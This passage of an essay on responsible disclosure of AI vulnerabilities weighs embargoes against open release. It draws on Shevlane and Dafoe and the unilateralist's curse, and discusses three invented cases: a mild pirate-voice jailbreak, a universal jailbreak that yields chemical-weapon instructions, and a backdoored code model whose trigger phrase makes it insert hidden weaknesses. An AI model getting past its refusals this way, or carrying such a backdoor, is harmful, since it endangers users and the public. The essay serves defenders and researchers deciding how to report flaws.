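These exceptions leave Transluce a lot of discretion, and an amateur who copied them could justify almost any decision. But the exception for attack prompts is unusually practical. A company can block the ten prompts in a report without fixing the weakness behind them, and a researcher who kept two others out of the report can use them to check whether the weakness is still there.

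An amateur can already use parts of these proposals:

| Proposal | What it offers a finder | What an amateur can do with it now |
|---|---|---|
| Longpre and co-authors' 2025 proposal | A standard report and limits for testing | Follow both, though the company may promise nothing in return |
| FLARE-AI | One report for many recipients | Write the report there, then send it by hand to anyone the demo doesn't reach |
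| CERT/CC | An intermediary that can contact several companies | Report to it directly or through FLARE-AI |
| Barton-Cooper and Gleave's clearinghouse | Independent grading, a limited embargo, credit and payment | Nothing yet |
| Transluce's policy | A deadline and reasons for departing from it | Copy the rules, without Transluce's standing |

### When does publishing help defenders more?

A deadline determines when to publish, but researchers must also judge whether publishing will do any good. *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge* (Shevlane and Dafoe, 2020) gives the most systematic account of how to judge this. It followed a dispute over GPT-2, an early text generator that OpenAI released in stages in 2019 because it feared mass-produced fake news. Critics of the staged release borrowed arguments from software security, such as that malicious people would build their own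 version anyway. Two master's students at Brown University replicated the model and published it to show that withholding it was futile.

Shevlane and Dafoe say such arguments depend on facts that differ from field to field. Publication helps attackers less if they would have gotten the knowledge anyway or can't use it. The people it helps most are in what they call a "Goldilocks zone", with enough skill to apply a finding but not enough to discover it. This zone differs for each part of a release. A bare insight mainly helps experts, while finished code helps people with very little skill. The exact wording of a jailbreak is an extreme case of something that people with very little skill can use.

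"The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge" lists factors that affect how much publication helps defenders, including whether they already knew about the problem, how many more people would work on it after publication, whether a good solution exists and how hard it is to spread. Software flaws usually have good solutions that spread easily. A company can often write a patch in weeks that removes the flaw completely, and many machines install it automatically. Locks are harder to fix. In 2003 a researcher published a way to work out a building's master key from one ordinary key, and the only complete remedy was to stop using master keys. Social habits may be even harder to change. Criminals have used AI to imitate a chief executive's voice on the telephone, and no patch can remove people's tendency to trust a familiar voice.

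They tentatively conclude that publishing AI research would increase misuse in a significant fraction of cases, and more often than publishing software flaws does. They were writing mainly about new AI abilities, such as generating text, so the conclusion doesn't transfer directly to attacks on AI systems. A jailbreak of a hosted model is closer to a software flaw, while a flaw in a downloadable model is more like the master key. They deliberately left out other benefits of openness, such as scientific progress and outsiders' ability to hold AI labs accountable.

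Shevlane and Dafoe's most demanding advice is that researchers should ask what decision they would want everyone in the field to make, and not excuse posting a new technique on the grounds that someone else will post it next month. Otherwise ten people could each publish the same dangerous result and each point to the other nine. But Shevlane and Dafoe also exclude the argument that a publication adds little to what is already public, which seems too strict. No decision made today can remove the jailbreaks already on GitHub, and a finder who ignored them would greatly overestimate the harm of posting one more variation.

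### How long should an embargo last?

If a researcher tells the developer first, the main danger during the embargo is that attackers find the flaw independently and use it while the public is unaware of it. A simple model with purely illustrative numbers shows how much this danger depends on how quickly attackers do this.

Let attackers discover the flaw at a constant rate r per day, and let the embargo last T days and end with a fix. The chance that they know about the flaw by day t is 1 − e^(−rt). Adding up this chance over the whole embargo gives the expected number of days on which attackers can use the flaw in secret:

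expected secret exposure = T − (1 − e^(−rT)) / r

For a hard-to-find flaw, we can assume a 15% chance of rediscovery in a year, the low end of one estimate for ordinary software. That makes r about 0.00045. For a flaw that many people could find with a current AI model, suppose r is 0.05, or roughly 5% a day.

| Length of embargo | Secret exposure at 15% a year | Secret exposure at 5% a day |
|---|---|---|
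| 10 days | 0.02 days | 2.1 days |
| 60 days | 0.8 days | 41 days |
| 90 days | 1.8 days | 70 days |

Now suppose the finder publishes everything at once, and the pressure forces a fix in 10 days, during which everybody is exposed. A 90-day embargo is clearly better for the flaw that is hard to find, because it leads to only 1.8 days of exposure. The same embargo leads to 70 days of exposure for the easy one, so publishing immediately looks better in that case. The two options are equal when r is about 0.27% a day, which corresponds to a 62% chance of rediscovery in a year.

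However, this comparison assumes that the developer takes 90 days to fix a flaw reported privately and only 10 to fix one made public. If a private report also led to a fix in 10 days, the expected secret exposure would be 2.1 days, even for the easy flaw. The case for publishing immediately therefore depends on the developer responding slowly to private reports as well as on attackers being fast. A finder can get some idea of the developer's speed by reporting privately and seeing whether anyone responds within a few days. For a flaw that others will soon find, a short deadline makes more sense than waiting 90 days or publishing immediately.

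The model's biggest weakness is that it counts a day when one secret attacker knows the flaw the same as a day when thousands do. In the easy-flaw example, publishing is better only if a public day does less than seven times as much harm as a secret one. A prompt posted on X could easily exceed that, since it may reach thousands of people who would never have found it themselves. But one capable group with a secret exploit may do more damage than a thousand people playing with a public one.

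The model also depends on a fix eventually arriving and protecting everyone. Some flaws are never fixed, so the exposure never ends under either plan. Attackers may already know about the flaw when the finder discovers it, as they did in the Symantec study. The value of r may also change, because a leak or even a hint can let others find the flaw quickly.

### Twenty finders and one release

Someone who weighs all this carefully can still be wrong, and it takes only one person to publish a secret. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016), in *The Unilateralist’s Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, show why this produces too many releases even if everyone involved means well. Suppose 20 people have independently found the same dangerous jailbreak. Releasing it would do more harm than good, and each of them has a 95% chance of realizing this. The chance that at least one gets it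 wrong and publishes is:

1 − (1 − 0.05)^20 ≈ 64%

If each person who finds an attack independently has a 5% chance of releasing it, the chance that at least one of them does is 23% with five finders and 92% with 50. This can happen even if none of them is careless or selfish, because the decision falls to whoever is most optimistic about the release, and the most optimistic of many people is probably too optimistic. The risk also grows with the number of companies that receive a fix early under an embargo, since any one of them can release it.

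The calculation assumes that the finders make their mistakes independently, but many jailbreakers talk in the same group chats and influence each other. If all 20 always reached the same judgment, the chance of a wrong release would fall back to 5%, so the figure for a real community is probably between 5% and the calculated figure.

Bostrom and colleagues suggest that the finders share their reasoning, although this may be impossible if they don't know about each other. They could also defer to a vote, or to an institution with authority over the question. A finder who is alone can imagine how a vote would go among everyone able to release the same thing. Finders could also require a larger benefit before acting. One version of the paper's model measures benefit in units equal to the typical error in the finders' estimates. In that version, a person deciding alone should act on any apparent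 benefit above zero, while two people should each wait for 0.54 units and four people for one unit.

An amateur could approximate a vote by asking two knowledgeable people and publishing only if at least two of the three agree. If each has an independent 5% chance of error, they would wrongly approve a release about 0.7% of the time. If all 20 finders did this with different advisers, the chance of at least one wrong release would fall from 64% to about 14%. The advisers should hear what the attack achieves but not how it works, since every extra person who knows the method could also release it.

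There are serious objections to deferring to the majority. Bostrom and colleagues concede that much of what people now regard as progress came from dissenters whom most of their contemporaries opposed. Their example is Daniel Ellsberg, who leaked the Pentagon Papers about the Vietnam War although most others with access presumably thought it wrong. *The Unilateralist’s “Curse” Is Mostly Good*, a reply on the forum LessWrong, goes further and argues that loyalty, punishment and difficulty already hold people back from acting alone, so another general reason for caution would only slow progress. Anyone who wants to stop a release should point to a specific harm.

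That rule works well for most jailbreaks, because bans, NDAs and legal worries already discourage finders from publishing, and mistakenly releasing something mild does very little harm. It works less well for the few findings that could help somebody kill many people, where one mistake could outweigh the benefits of many correct releases. Finders also have personal reasons to publish, such as gaining followers and job offers, which make excessive releases more likely. The mathematical model leaves these reasons out.

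### A narrow jailbreak with mild answers

In a hypothetical case, a student notices that a popular hosted chatbot will swear and write insulting poems if the user asks it to talk like a pirate. The student tries the same approach with a few other prohibited subjects, and the chatbot refuses them all.

The argument for open release is very strong when a prompt only gets a model to write insulting poems. Posting the full prompt lets anyone check the claim, gives other developers a test case and leaves researchers a dated record. Attackers gain almost nothing, because people can write insulting poems without help. Even if 20 students found the trick and one released it unwisely, the result would be some insulting poems. Transluce would treat this as a behavioral flaw and might reasonably publish it without telling the developer first.

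So the student can publish everything the same day and send the developer a copy through its feedback form. Waiting 60 days would protect hardly anyone. It could also teach the student that reporting jailbreaks is slow and pointless, and they might then not report a more important finding.

Two things could change this. The first is the jailbreak's scope, since a few refusals don't prove that it is narrow. If the pirate voice also weakened the chatbot's refusals on topics such as drugs or hacking, the student should stop, report it privately and give the developer time to find out how far the problem goes. The second is the product. On a website that writes stories for children, the same trick could put the output in front of people who never asked for it, and the owner of a small site may be able to block it in an afternoon, so the student should tell the owner first and wait a few days.

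### A universal jailbreak that gives weapons help

In another invented case, a hobbyist finds one prompt that gets a leading hosted model to answer nearly any prohibited request. One of the answers looks like usable instructions for making a chemical weapon.

The hobbyist should stop testing and report the jailbreak that day. The developer needs to know the exact prompt, the model's version, the time of the conversation and how the hobbyist accessed the model. If the report includes the conversation ID, the developer may be able to find the answer in its own records, so the hobbyist doesn't have to email dangerous instructions. The hobbyist also shouldn't ask a chemist friend to check the recipe.

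A hobbyist can report an attack through OpenAI's or Anthropic's bounty program, which pays but requires an NDA that may prevent them from warning other companies. Reporting by email or web form is unpaid but doesn't require an NDA. If nobody replies within a few days, or the prompt works on several companies' models, CERT/CC is the best intermediary available to an amateur.

Even in this case, supporters of open release can reasonably point out that developers have ignored similar reports, and that a company can play down a redacted screenshot more easily than a prompt anyone can try. Publishing the prompt would also let other developers start building defenses immediately and show the public that a safeguard it relies on doesn't work. If attackers are likely to find the jailbreak soon anyway, withholding it for long mainly protects the company.

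It would be a mistake to follow that argument all the way to publishing the prompt.

 

Fixing the model doesn't remove instructions that a capable group has already copied. A public account that leaves out the method can still provide most of the pressure on the company to make the fix. After 60 days, the hobbyist could publish the date of the original report, the model's name, the general kind of harm and the company's response, if any. This puts less pressure on the company than a working prompt would, so the fix may take longer, but that delay seems acceptable for weapons that could kill many people.

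The hobbyist can later publish a general description of the technique, once the prompt has stopped working on the original model and on other leading ones. At that point the description would help researchers and be much less useful to attackers. Old fixes sometimes fail, so the hobbyist should test again before publishing and should share the full prompt only with researchers who have a good reason to see it. The hobbyist should never publish the instructions themselves. Barton-Cooper and Gleave's proposal for narrower NDAs makes nearly the same distinction.

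### A poisoned model that nobody can recall

In the last invented case, a freelance programmer discovers a backdoor in a free model that they and thousands of others have downloaded to help them write code. When a certain ordinary-looking phrase appears in the input, the model adds a hidden weakness to the code it writes. The model's developer can withdraw the file and release a clean version, but can't change the copies already on other people's computers.

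An embargo achieves much less for a backdoored downloadable model than for a hosted one, because users are still exposed after the 90 days end. During the embargo, whoever planted the backdoor already knows the trigger phrase, while people who could protect themselves by switching to another model don't know that they need to. The flaw might not count as a security vulnerability under Transluce's definition, since it's doubtful that a feasible fix exists. Transluce also lists downloadable models as a case in which it may withhold details.

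The argument for open release is therefore stronger than in the weapons case, at least for the warning. Only users can stop using the copies they have, so they need to know the model's name, the affected versions, what the backdoor does and how to recognize the file. The programmer should first contact the developer and the site that hosts the model, but waiting several days probably gives them enough time to prepare a clean version, remove the old one and write a notice. A longer embargo is worthwhile only if they use the time to protect people, such as by privately warning companies that have built the model into their products.

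Whether to publish the trigger phrase is less clear. Publishing it would let companies filter it out of their inputs immediately and let other researchers confirm the finding. Otherwise they have to trust a stranger, as with the withheld botulinum toxin sequence. But many people who use the model will never read the warning, and anyone who knows the phrase could plant it in a document or web page that those users' copies of the model will read.

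A reasonable compromise is to publish the warning first and give the phrase privately to the developer, the hosting site, CERT/CC and a few researchers who can verify it. The programmer could publish the phrase some weeks later, once the most exposed companies have had time to replace the model. Most people still using it by then don't follow such news, and few of them would hear the warning even if the programmer waited another year. If the backdoor did something worse, such as letting a stranger take over the computer, the case for keeping the phrase private much longer would be stronger. Skilled attackers might still find the phrase once they knew which model to examine, which is another reason for the warning to tell people plainly to stop using the file.
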